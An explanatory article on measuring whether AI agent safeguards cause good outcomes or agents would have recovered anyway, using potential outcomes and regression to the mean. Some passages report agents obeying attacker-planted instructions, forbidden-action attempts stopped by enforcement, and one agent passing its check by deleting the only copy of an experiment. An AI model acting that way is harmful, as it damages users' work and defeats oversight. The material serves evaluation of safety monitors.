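# Separating the effect of AI agent safeguards from spontaneous recovery

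## What it means for a safeguard to have caused a good outcome

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, with its recorded steps. Runs go wrong often enough that operators add safeguards. A safeguard is any mechanism outside the agent's policy (the model and instructions that choose its actions) that is meant to prevent or repair a bad outcome. Examples include a filter on dangerous commands and a human reviewer who approves payments. To judge a safeguard, an evaluator has to find out whether runs end better because of it.

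Coding agents commonly get stuck rereading a file that hasn't changed. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) describes a system that Meta built for loops like this. At fixed intervals, a second model inspects the agent's recorded steps. If it reports a problem, the run becomes a flagged run, and the system inserts a message (the intervention) telling the agent to stop and reuse the file contents it already has. If the agent then moves on and finishes the job, the log contains the flag, the message and the good outcome, but no record of what the agent would have done without the message.

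### Four routes to a good ending

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) prints a real trace in which a coding agent repeated an earlier call without having edited any source file, then received a reminder, headed "Loop detected", to change approach. Perhaps without the reminder the agent would have kept reading until it ran out of steps, but the trace alone can establish only that the reminder arrived.

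Agents often correct their own errors, so a good outcome after a safeguard intervenes may not be due to the safeguard. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents corrected 725 of 1,403 errors themselves. In one of its examples, a shopping agent keeps switching between two product pages after establishing that one product is over budget and the other meets every requirement. It eventually picks the right product with no outside help and no visible sign that it noticed the loop. A warning delivered one step earlier would have looked very effective. In practice, guidance from Meta's monitor can arrive late because the monitor runs alongside the agent to avoid slowing it down, and Nanda and colleagues noticed cases in which the agent had already recovered without it.

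Feedback from the environment can also help an agent recover. Coding agents work among automated tests, and a failing test exposes a mistake whether or not the agent was looking for one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of their tasks. Agents working in a computer terminal usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of their tasks. The paper attributes the difference to richer feedback in software engineering, which is plausible, though the two sets of tasks surely differ in other ways.

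Sometimes the environment blocks the error. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test condition in which Llama 3.1 had an attempt rate of 82% for forbidden actions but an effect rate of 41%, because enforcement outside the model stopped about half of the attempts. Whether such a permission check counts as a safeguard or as part of the environment depends on what the evaluator is testing. If the evaluator is testing a warning message, the check is part of the environment, and the message gets no credit for actions the check would have stopped anyway. A step limit can also produce a harmless ending. *SEAM* (2026), a test of whether computer-use agents commit harmful actions, recorded a near-zero harm rate for GPT-6.1-sol at high reasoning effort, but 94.7% of those runs had hit the 40-step limit, as had 74.7% of the runs on harmless versions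 of the same tasks. *SEAM* does not treat the low rate as further evidence of safety.

The remaining route is luck. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and software draws one at random, so the same agent can take different paths from the same starting point. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 software issues. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. Results still varied when the sampling temperature was set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in another.

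An agent stuck in a loop evidently also has some chance of escaping by luck. *CANDID* (2026) sampled four actions at points where an agent was repeating itself. The four actions were all different in 47.7% of cases and all identical in only 8.4%, though a different action is not necessarily a better one.

Self-correction, an environment that tolerates mistakes, and lucky sampling all count as spontaneous recovery, since each would have produced the good outcome without the safeguard. A warning might work only because it prompts the agent to sample a new response. The safeguard still caused the good outcome in that case, but almost any other text might have done the same.

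### Two potential outcomes for every run

Statisticians use potential outcomes to make "would have happened anyway" precise. Let Y be 1 if a run ends well and 0 if it ends badly. Each flagged run has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the value of Y if the safeguard intervenes, and Y(0) is its value if the run continues from the same point without intervention. The effect of the intervention on that run is Y(1) − Y(0), which can be 1, 0 or −1.

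The evaluator must first define a good outcome, and researchers differ on the definition. *Failure as a Process* (2026) uses "error" for a problematic step and "failure" for the final outcome of the run. Duan and colleagues count a recovery when the agent resolves the local error, even if it never completes the task. Rahman and colleagues count one only when the agent solves the task. A loop warning could easily have a large effect on looping and none on the number of tasks solved. Task success can also be the wrong outcome to measure for a safeguard against harm. In one run that passed its check, the agent had freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment.

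For any one run, the evaluator sees either the outcome with the message, Y(1), or the outcome without it, Y(0), but never both. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Restarting the agent doesn't solve it, because the second run has its own random draws and may never reach the same loop. Unlike with hospital patients, an engineer can sometimes save the state of an agent's run and continue it twice, once with the message and once without. That gets much closer to the missing outcome, provided the engineer can also control the randomness.

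The two potential outcomes give four types of run. Some runs end well with or without the intervention, and others end badly either way. A rescue is a run that ends badly without the intervention and well with it, so Y(0) = 0 and Y(1) = 1. A disruption is a run that would have ended well but ends badly because of the intervention. Disruptions are easy to forget. One may occur when an agent rereads a file for a good reason, gets a warning about looping, and drops a sound plan.

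### The average effect, and an example with 100 runs

We cannot measure a safeguard's effect on a single run, but we can estimate its average effect over many runs. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) begins with this distinction between individual and average effects. The average effect is the share of runs that would end well if the safeguard intervened in all of them, minus the share that would end well if it intervened in none.

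Let *a* be the share of flagged runs that end well either way, *r* the share of rescues, *d* the share of disruptions and *b* the share that end badly either way, so that the four add up to 1. If every run receives the intervention, the runs that end well are those that would have done so anyway plus the rescues, *a* + *r*. If no run receives it, they are *a* + *d*, because a disruption is by definition a run that does well when left alone. So

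average effect = (*a* + *r*) − (*a* + *d*) = *r* − *d*.

The average effect is the rescue rate minus the disruption rate. The share *a* of runs that recover with or without the intervention cancels out of this difference, but the safeguard's log still records each of those runs as a flag followed by a good outcome.

For example, 100 flagged runs might include 50 that end well with or without the safeguard, 30 rescues, 10 disruptions and 10 that end badly either way.

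| | Ends well without intervention | Ends badly without intervention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends well with intervention | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Ends badly with intervention | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The safeguard intervenes in all 100 runs, and its log shows 80% recovery. Without the intervention, 60% would have ended well. The effect is therefore 20 percentage points, a quarter of the logged recovery rate. Of the 80 logged recoveries, 30 are rescues. That share, 37.5%, is the probability of necessity, which is the chance that a treated run that ended well would otherwise have ended badly.

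The size of the safeguard's measured effect depends on which runs are counted. If these 100 flagged runs came out of 1,000, and the safeguard left the other 900 alone, a 20-point rise in success among the flagged runs is a 2-point rise across all runs.

An average effect can also hide individual effects that cancel out. UC Davis' *Chapter 1*, a set of notes on the Hernán and Robins textbook, reproduces a table of 20 imaginary patients in which treatment saves six, kills six and makes no difference to the other eight, for an average effect of zero. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this in real agents. They gave an agent out-of-date information in simulated household tasks, then compared two continuations from the same state, one of which had the software look at the environment again. Over 106 tasks, looking again produced 17 rescues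 and 10 disruptions, a net gain of 6.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to 16.0, so the true gain may be zero). When the agent's information had been correct from the start, it produced 2 rescues and 6 disruptions.

Xiao and colleagues could count rescues because they had both continuations of each task. An evaluator who has only a treated arm and an untreated arm (comparable runs in which the safeguard is absent or stays silent) learns the two totals, 80% and 60%. Those totals show an effect of 20 points, but not how many rescues and disruptions produced it. There could have been 20 rescues and no disruptions, 40 rescues and 20 disruptions, or any combination in between.

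Even when every task is run both with and without a safeguard, chance can produce apparent rescues. Suppose a warning has no effect and an agent succeeds 60% of the time with or without it. If each of 100 tasks is run once in each condition, with independent draws, about 24 will succeed only with the warning and about 24 only without it. The difference is near zero, as it should be, but reporting only the "rescues" would make the warning look effective. Lewis's paired results show why both counts matter. His package combines loop warnings with trimming of old tool output. When the agent was short of room for its working text, 34 of 169 tasks succeeded only with the package and 5 only without it. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, though the trimming may account for most of it. With ample room, 9 tasks succeeded only with the package and 10 only without it. Because each task was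 run only once in each condition, we can't tell whether any of those 19 was a true rescue or disruption.

### Detection accuracy, recovery and effect

Three different numbers circulate as evidence that a safeguard works, and only one of them is its effect.

Detection accuracy measures how often a flag correctly identifies an agent that is looping or about to fail. In the 100-run example, every flagged agent may have been looping, which would make the flag perfectly accurate as a loop detector, but it is right only 40 times in 100 as a forecast of failure. Neither score measures how the message affects the agent.

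Recovery after intervention measures how treated runs end. Nanda and colleagues report that agents recovered in 4,723 of 5,194 runs that received a single intervention, about 91%. A judging model counted a recovery if the flagged misbehaviour stopped and the agent made clear progress over the next 15 steps. All of those agents got the message, so the 91% corresponds to the 80% in the example, and the matching untreated figure is missing. (Meta did run separate randomised comparisons, with other outcome measures.)

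A safeguard's causal effect is the difference between outcomes with and without it, and it can be negative even when the safeguard detects failures very accurately. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail. Given one failing and one succeeding example, it ranked the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. They then had it undo the agent's last step whenever it predicted failure. On a question-answering benchmark, success fell from 64% to 38% for an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 and stayed at 70.3% for one built on GLM-4.7. They estimated that even a perfect predictor that intervened only in runs bound to fail would have raised success on that benchmark by just 4 to 8 percentage points, because most failing runs still failed after the correction.

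Their arithmetic also shows when detection matters. Suppose a share *p* of flagged runs would fail if left alone, and the intervention repairs a fraction *R* of those but causes a fraction *D* of the others to fail. The effect is *pR* − (1 − *p*)*D*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *D*/(*R* + *D*). In the 100-run example, *p* is 40%, *R* is 30 out of 40 and *D* is 10 out of 60, so the effect is again 30 − 10 = 20 points, and the break-even value of *p* is about 18%. A less accurate detector that flagged mostly healthy runs could push *p* below that value, and the same intervention would then do net harm. A better detector raises *p*, but if the intervention repairs no runs, the effect can't be positive at any value of *p*.

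Treating the recovery rate in the logs as a safeguard's effect can waste money and reduce safety, because teams may keep safeguards that do nothing and remove ones that work. Suppose agents recover 80% of the time after a loop warning on easy tasks, where 80% would have recovered anyway, and 30% of the time after human review on hard cases, where only 5% would have. A manager who sees only the logs would keep the warning and cut the reviewer, who was responsible for all of the improvement. Vasudev and colleagues write that people often assume a highly accurate critic is safe to deploy, and in their tests acting on that assumption would have lowered one agent's success rate by 26 points. Trusting an ineffective safeguard may do more harm than removing an effective one. A team that believes its warning repairs four in five runs may give the agent wider permissions, or move it to a system without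 the tests and access checks that had been catching its errors, leaving only the warning to catch them.

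## Before-and-after comparisons and regression to the mean

Testing a safeguard takes the fewest runs when the test reuses cases that have already gone wrong. An engineer collects the tasks an agent failed, or the harmful requests it obeyed, adds the safeguard, reruns the same cases and counts how many end well. The old failures are the "before" and the new results are the "after". The design needs no untreated arm, and it uses every run on a case where there is something to fix.

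Every case on the list failed the first time, so a rerun can only match the old result or beat it. If the agent's behaviour varies at all between runs, some cases will pass the second time even without the safeguard, and counting those passes as its successes overstates its effect. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for a bad result to do better when measured again with nothing changed. It also made speed cameras look more effective than they were, because authorities tended to put them up where crashes had recently been frequent.

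### Galton's formula

Francis Galton described regression to the mean in 1886, using the heights of parents and their children. When parents were two inches taller than average, their children averaged only about an inch and a third above it. The pattern also runs backwards, with very tall people tending to have parents shorter than themselves, so no force was pulling families towards average height. An extreme measurement is usually due partly to luck that doesn't carry over to the next one.

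Suppose two measurements of the same cases have the same mean μ, the same spread and a correlation of ρ. If the relation between them is a straight line, a case that first scored *x* has an expected second score of

μ + ρ(*x* − μ).

A case's expected return towards the mean is therefore (1 − ρ) times its distance from the mean, which is zero when the correlation ρ is 1 and the full distance when ρ is 0.

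*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) provides data for estimating this correlation in a real agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran five times on each of 87 professional tasks, scored from 0 to 1. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. Differences between tasks therefore made up 78% of the total variance, which is also the expected correlation between two runs of the same task. A task that scored 0.5 below average would gain about 0.11 on a rerun, averaged over very different tasks. The median task had a standard deviation of 0.007 across runs, while the unstable tasks had one of 0.35, so a minority of tasks produces nearly all of the regression to the mean.

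### The pass/fail version

Many agent tests record only a pass or a fail. Each prompt in such a test has its own unobserved probability of failure, *p*, and a prompt the agent has just failed is more likely to have a high *p*. How much more likely depends on how *p* varies across prompts.

A convenient assumption is that *p* follows a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the same family to model how often repeated attacks on a prompt succeed. The density of *p* is proportional to *p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹. By Bayes' rule, seeing one failure multiplies that density by *p*, which turns Beta(*a*, *b*) into Beta(*a* + 1, *b*). The failure rate on a retest is the mean of the new distribution:

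(*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

With Beta(1, 4), 20% of prompts fail at first, and 2/6, or 33%, of those fail again. Two identical passes through 1,000 such prompts would on average look like this:

| | Fails second time | Passes second time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails first time | 67 | 133 | 200 |
| Passes first time | 133 | 667 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

An engineer who adds a useless safeguard and retests only the 200 prompts that failed will see 133 of them pass, an apparent improvement of 67%. The retest leaves out the prompts that passed the first time, 133 of which would now fail.

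A stricter entry rule only partly solves the problem. After *k* failures in *k* tries, the expected retest failure rate is (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *k*), so requiring three failures in three tries raises it to 4/8, or 50%. Only about 29 of the 1,000 prompts would qualify, and half of those would still pass next time. Under this distribution, the expected rate reaches 90% only after 35 failures in a row.

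The overall failure rate can't tell an evaluator how large the effect will be. If a fifth of prompts always fail and the rest never do, the failure rate is again 20% but every failure repeats. If every prompt fails one time in five, 80% of failures vanish on a rerun. What matters is the correlation ρ between the results of two identical runs, and for any distribution of *p*, not only a Beta, the share of failures that pass on the next run is

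(1 − ρ)(1 − μ),

where μ is now the overall failure rate. This is Galton's formula again. Counting a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, a failed case lies 1 − μ from the mean, and it returns by a fraction 1 − ρ of that distance. For Beta(1, 4), ρ is 1/6 and the product is 5/6 × 4/5, or 67%. At a given correlation, the return is largest when failures are rare, which is the usual situation in safety testing.

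### How often identical reruns change

*WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web-development agents, compares an agent working alone with the same agent helped by a simulated user. The user gives feedback only after a first attempt fails, so the comparison unintentionally repeats the first attempt under identical conditions. Even with the sampling temperature at zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed on one first attempt and failed on the other. For a second model, the figure was 12.7%. On one project, the agent solved none of the tasks on the first attempt when working alone and 25% when paired with a user who had not yet given feedback.

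Results on desktop tasks also vary between runs. In *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), between 11.8% and 20.4% of 361 tasks, depending on the model, scored zero in some of the three runs and above zero in others. Even the opening screenshots differed because of clocks, notifications and changing web pages.

A flip rate counts changes in both directions, whereas a before-and-after study counts only the failures that turn into passes. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots alone, passed 52.5% of 278 interface tasks in each of two runs, yet 17.3% of the tasks, about 48, flipped. Because the pass rate was the same in both runs, about 24 tasks flipped each way. So about 24 of the 132 tasks that failed the first time, or 18%, passed the second time with nothing changed.

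The same arithmetic can be applied to other published counts. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on operations-research problems. The model solved 18 of the 32 easy problems at least once and 7 every time, and 11 of the 34 hard problems at least once and 1 every time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 tasks every time, passed 10 every time and had mixed results on 35. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, five times on each of 50 desktop tasks. It earned full credit in every run on 42 tasks, in no run on 6 and in some runs on 2. With a faster input and output method, results varied on 5 tasks.

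| Agent and tasks | Source | Failures that would pass on an identical rerun |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, easy operations research | *ORAgentBench* | 19% |
| GPT-5 mini, interface tasks | *ComponentBench* | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra, desktop, faster input and output | *cua-speedrun* | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, hard operations research | *ORAgentBench* | 11% |
| Small coding agent | *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | 7% |
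| GPT-6 Astra, desktop, standard | *cua-speedrun* | 6% |

All of these are far below the 67% of the Beta(1, 4) example, because most benchmark tasks are either well within an agent's reach or well beyond it. The two GPT-6 Astra figures rest on six or seven failures per run, so the gap between them means little. Still, a safeguard that appears to rescue 15% of failed tasks may have had no effect. Some test sets are much less stable. *AgentLens* (2026) deliberately used a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, and found that the model passed 15 of 32 test scenarios in all five runs, failed one in all five and was inconsistent on the other 16. Nearly every scenario it failed was therefore one it sometimes passed without help.

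Refusals of harmful requests also vary. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models, five times at each temperature, and had another model label each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature zero, the label changed at least once for 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature one, it changed for 12.6% to 23.6%. In 20 tries across several temperatures, one request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones. An evaluator who happened to see one of the full answers would record a jailbreak that usually wouldn't recur on a rerun, even if the added safeguard did nothing. Some of the label changes came from the labelling model rather than the model under test. Labelling errors also cause regression to the mean, because a refusal wrongly marked as compliance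 counts as a failure and will probably be labelled correctly next time.

Sediqin and colleagues measured this regression directly. They treated one run of each task as the recorded result, as a benchmark would, then repeated 50 tasks five times with each of five agents. Of 74 recorded failures, 21 (28%) were unstable, meaning that their repeats didn't all fall in the same band of pass, partial or fail. The average score on unstable failures rose by 0.27 to 0.67, depending on the agent, while the average on unstable passes fell by 0.12 to 0.31. Across all tasks, the average change was close to zero. As they point out, the directions are partly a matter of arithmetic, because an unstable failure can only improve. The same applies to a before-and-after study that starts from failures, and those failures often come from a single run. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that too many papers on agents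 report only one run.

Some before-and-after gains are too large to be chance recoveries. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) reran the failures of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with software that fed error messages back to it and allowed retries. They separated failures that had produced some error signal from those that had produced none, which the software should have done little to fix. On one question-answering set, 76.9% of the failures with a signal became successes, compared with 1.3% of those without, a gap that regression to the mean can't explain. On spreadsheet tasks the figures were 21.5% and 17.4%, so most of the apparent repairs might have happened anyway. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups contain different kinds of failure, and a task that first failed without a signal may produce an error message on the rerun and so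 benefit from the software.

### A test on runs that obeyed an attacker

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, built DART, a safeguard that tracks an agent's internal activations for a shift towards harm and responds with a written reminder. To compare possible interventions, they collected 111 runs in which one of three Qwen3 models had carried out an instruction planted by an attacker. They rebuilt the context just before the harmful action, applied an intervention and had the model generate its next step again. They counted the intervention as a success if the model dropped the attacker's action and carried on with the user's task.

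The main alternative to the reminder was a "soft suffix", a string of eight artificial word-vectors optimised to encourage refusal and to push the model's activations away from a direction associated with the attack. As a control, the researchers replaced that direction with a random one.

| Intervention | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reminder | 52% | 47% | 20% |
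| Suffix, direction learned from other kinds of task | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Suffix, direction learned from the same kind of task | 24% | 5% | 7% |
| Suffix, random direction | 5% | 5% | 13% |

The random direction did as well as the learned ones on Qwen3-32B and better on Qwen3-30B-A3B, so using a learned direction did not make the suffix more effective on those models. But this control doesn't measure spontaneous recovery, because the optimiser was still tuning the random-direction suffix to encourage refusal.

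Whether regression could have inflated the reminder's score depends on how the models produced the original runs. The regeneration was greedy, meaning the model always chose the most probable next token. If the original runs were also greedy, an untreated model would repeat its action from the same context, apart from small numerical differences, and there would be no regression to inflate the score. If the original runs used random sampling, the model obeyed in some of the 111 only because of an unlucky draw, and greedy regeneration would have corrected those without the reminder. Wang and colleagues describe greedy decoding for their main experiments but don't specify it for these 111 runs.

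A companion test nearly rules out spontaneous recovery as the explanation for the reminder's effect on Qwen3-14B. The researchers took 37 cases in which the model had obeyed, then edited its activations directly at six layers and several strengths. The best setting succeeded in 68% of cases. At strength zero, which amounts to no treatment, none of the cases changed. The paper reports this as 0 of 222, but that counts each of the 37 cases once per layer. A result of 0 of 37 is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 8%, still well below the reminder's 52%. The other two models had no untreated arm, and on Qwen3-30B-A3B the reminder beat the random suffix by only 7 points.

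Since all 111 runs had gone wrong, the test could not show whether the reminder disrupts runs that are going well. Wang and colleagues checked this separately by adding the reminder to 32 clean contexts. Qwen3-14B still made a tool call in all of them, and called the same function as before in 94%.

### A score that kept falling

Regression to the mean seems especially likely when a safeguard acts whenever a score drops, because some drops are noise and the next score will tend to be higher. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested such a safeguard on language models playing students with ADHD. Every four turns, four judging models rated how strongly the character showed its symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54. In the adaptive conditions, a correction followed whenever the rating had moved about 4.3 points or more from its first value.

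The study also had 200 conversations with no intervention, in which the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns without rebounding and was still falling at the end. The low scores reflected a real drift, so regression to the mean can't explain why the corrected conversations scored higher. The most successful correction, an instruction written for the particular behaviour that had faded, left the average at 18.9 and cut the later rate of decline by 87%. That figure may overstate its effect, because the instruction drew on the same rating items that the judges used for the outcome.

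Here a before-and-after comparison would have erred in the other direction. A short reminder after each large drop slowed the later decline by 27% compared with untreated conversations, but scores in the reminded conversations still fell from 26.6 to 10.6, so the reminder would have appeared to fail. The "before" score is a poor substitute for the missing untreated outcome whenever the problem would get better or worse on its own.

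The untreated average covers all 200 conversations, not only those that had crossed the threshold. This probably makes little difference in this study, because the conversations with adaptive reminders received a median of five corrections, the maximum possible, so most of them were over the threshold at every check. With a rarer trigger, the untreated average could fall even if the few conversations that had crossed the threshold were recovering on their own.

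### Fairer comparisons

The simplest fix is to select cases using one set of runs and measure the safeguard's effect using another. The evaluator runs each selected case again, once without the safeguard and once with it. The new run without the safeguard replaces the original run as the "before". In the Beta(1, 4) example, 33% of the selected prompts would fail again without the safeguard. With a useless safeguard, 33% would also fail, so the measured effect would be zero. With a safeguard that halved every prompt's chance of failing, 17% would fail, so the measured effect would be 17 points, compared with 83 in the before-and-after count.

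In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) test single-step repairs of failed runs. They return the agent to the step in question and let it finish the task many times with the repaired action and many times with the original one. They credit the repair only with the difference between the two, because the original action sometimes succeeds on a rerun too. Picking the best of several repairs brings back regression to the mean, because the top score is partly due to luck. They therefore choose repairs using five of the agent's ten continuations and score them on the other five, averaging over 50 random splits.

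Liao and Liang also describe looser rules in published work, such as accepting a repair if a single replay turns the failure into a success, or if two out of three replays succeed. Suppose a repair has no effect on a case that would succeed 30% of the time anyway. It would pass the single-replay rule 30% of the time and the two-out-of-three rule about 22% of the time. A method that tries a dozen useless repairs on such a case will probably accept at least one of them.

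Even with fresh runs of both arms, the comparison is still misleading if the arms contain different kinds of cases. An evaluator might compare treated failures with ordinary untreated traffic. In the Beta example, the treated cases fail 33% of the time and ordinary traffic only 20%, so the useless safeguard would appear to do harm. The untreated cases have to be selected by the same rule as the treated ones, at the same point in the run.

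Wang and colleagues do this in another test by comparing each intervention with no intervention on the same runs flagged by DART. Among 42 flagged runs of Qwen3-14B, the attack failed in 95% with the reminder and 55% without intervention. Among 35 flagged runs of the smaller Qwen3-8B, it failed in 71% with the reminder and 77% without it, so the 71% alone is not evidence that the reminder helped.

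## How often agents recover when left alone

An evaluator can also get untreated cases from a separate study of runs in which nobody intervened. The medical equivalent is a natural-history study, which follows untreated patients over time and can provide the comparison group for a new treatment. According to *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making*, US drug regulators require a control partly to tell a drug's effect from spontaneous change in the disease. They normally expect the control patients to come from the same population and period as the treated ones. They sometimes accept an outside group, mainly for rare diseases and diseases with high and predictable mortality. *External controls for rare disease drug development* cites treatments for Gaucher disease type 1 and hereditary tyrosinemia type 1 among those approved this way.

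If nearly every untreated patient gets worse, a handful of recoveries can show that a drug works. Agents recover on their own too often for so few recoveries to show that a safeguard works, and the rate varies a lot with the model and the kind of error. "Untreated" also needs defining. *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* points out that patients in natural-history studies often receive the standard care of the day, which may slow the disease. Similarly, an agent left alone still has its built-in retries and self-checks. These belong in the baseline if the safeguard being tested is added to them.

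### Errors in 1,259 unassisted runs

Duan and colleagues carried out a natural-history study of agents. Their dataset, ReInBench, covers 1,259 runs on two public sets of tasks. In 986 runs, agents built on three models operated a desktop computer through its graphical interface, working in browsers, documents and spreadsheets. In the other 273, an agent built on GPT-5 carried out tasks on websites.

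Two language models independently marked the errors in each run, and three researchers then checked every label. An error's onset is the step at which it first appears. For each error, the annotators specified an observable state that would show it was gone, and they dated the recovery to the first step at which that state appeared in the record. In one run, an agent filling in a flight search clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" there at step 4. It noticed the mistake at step 5 and reopened the airline's page at step 8. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent gave no visible sign of having noticed the error.

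| Agent's model | Tasks | Errors | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Computer use | 588 | 268 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Computer use | 343 | 226 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Computer use | 271 | 165 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 201 | 66 | 32.8% |

The three computer-use agents together recovered from 54.8% of their errors. The web agent's lower rate may not mean that web errors are harder to fix, because that agent also used a different model and different surrounding software. Its records also had no screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some recoveries.

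The computer-use models are easier to compare because they attempted the same tasks. On tasks where all three made errors, the recovery rates were 43.8% for the older Claude model, 64.4% for the newer one and 52.7% for Kimi K2.5. The gap between the two Claude models is as large as before, but Kimi K2.5's lead over the older Claude model shrinks from 15 percentage points to 9.

Most recoveries were quick. The median was two steps on computer-use tasks and three on web tasks, though the longest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. Agents that noticed an error usually did so within about one step, but the time they then took to correct it varied much more. These medians exclude errors that agents never recovered from, which made up nearly half of the errors on computer-use tasks. An operator who waits two steps on those tasks should therefore expect most errors to remain.

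Duan and colleagues also compared recovery with task completion. Among the 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. The large gap between all and none doesn't measure the benefit of recovering, because an easy task makes both recovery and completion more likely. Partial recovery did no better than none, perhaps because a run needs at least two errors to count as partial, which excludes runs with a single error. Full recovery didn't guarantee completion either, since 40% of the runs in which the agent fixed every recorded error still failed.

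### Whether one recovery helps the next

Duan and colleagues conclude that recovering from one error helps an agent recover from later errors of the same type. They paired each recovered error with every later error in the same run. The agent also recovered from the later error in 76.0% of the 200 same-type pairs and 47.5% of the 413 different-type pairs. Agents may well learn during a run, but these figures could be similar even if they didn't.

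Suppose half of all errors are of easy types, from which agents recover 90% of the time, and half are of hard types, from which they recover 20% of the time. Suppose also that agents learn nothing. The average rate is 55%, close to the 54.8% on computer-use tasks. But an error from which the agent has just recovered is probably an easy one, so the chance of recovering from another of the same type is

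(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.2) = 77%.

That is about what Duan and colleagues observed. Picking cases by their first result is misleading here, as it was in the before-and-after counts.

The counting rules strengthen the pattern. An error that comes back after a recovery counts as a new error, so an agent that types into the wrong field four times and fixes it each time contributes six successful same-type pairs. An agent that had learned from the first recovery might not have repeated the mistake.

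The evidence on speed has a similar weakness. When the agent recovered from both errors in a same-type pair, the second recovery took no longer than the first in 79.4% of cases, compared with 52.5% for pairs of different types. Ties count as support for learning, and two similar errors that each take a step or two to fix will often tie. A better test would look at errors that followed an *unrecovered* error of the same type, but Duan and colleagues don't report results for those. That test would also be imperfect because the earlier error would still be hindering the agent.

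### Predicting recovery at onset

If an operator could predict which errors an agent will fix on its own, a safeguard could leave those alone. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to make this prediction. It takes the task and up to five steps of the run, ending with the error. Several classifiers, trained on how earlier errors turned out, score the text and screenshots. A language model reads the same steps and predicts, yes or no, whether the agent will recover. A final layer combines the scores with this forecast, weighting the scores differently depending on the forecast, and adjusts for the model behind the agent.

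ReCoF was tested on 238 computer-use errors from held-out tasks. The main score, macro-F1, is calculated for each of the two labels, "will recover" and "won't recover", and then averaged. For each label, it balances precision (the share of errors given the label that were labelled correctly) against recall (the share of errors belonging to the label that were given it).

| Agent's model | Macro-F1, ReCoF | Macro-F1, best alternative | Share of lasting errors found | Share of "won't recover" forecasts that were right |
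|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 68.8% | 75% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 72.9% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.0% | 61.7% | 59% | 71% |

The context when an error begins does help predict whether the agent will recover, but roughly three in ten of the errors that ReCoF predicts will last go away without intervention. The largest gain was on Kimi K2.5, but the published percentages imply only 55 test errors for that model, 18 of which the agent never recovered from. Always predicting recovery would have been right for 67% of those 55 errors, compared with 77% for ReCoF.

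The researchers gave ReCoF the location of each error, so a working system would also need a detector, whose mistakes would affect the results. More importantly, they didn't intervene on any errors, so it remains unknown whether intervening only on those marked as lasting would produce more rescues.

### Which errors count, and what counts as recovery

Newer agents do much worse in some other studies. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) saved the state of the environment just after each of 129 errors that agents had made in ordinary use of software tools, then had other agents continue from there. With no assistance, the best of 12 models, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21% of the errors it faced and recovered completely in 16% of cases. Complete recovery averaged 2% across all 12 models.

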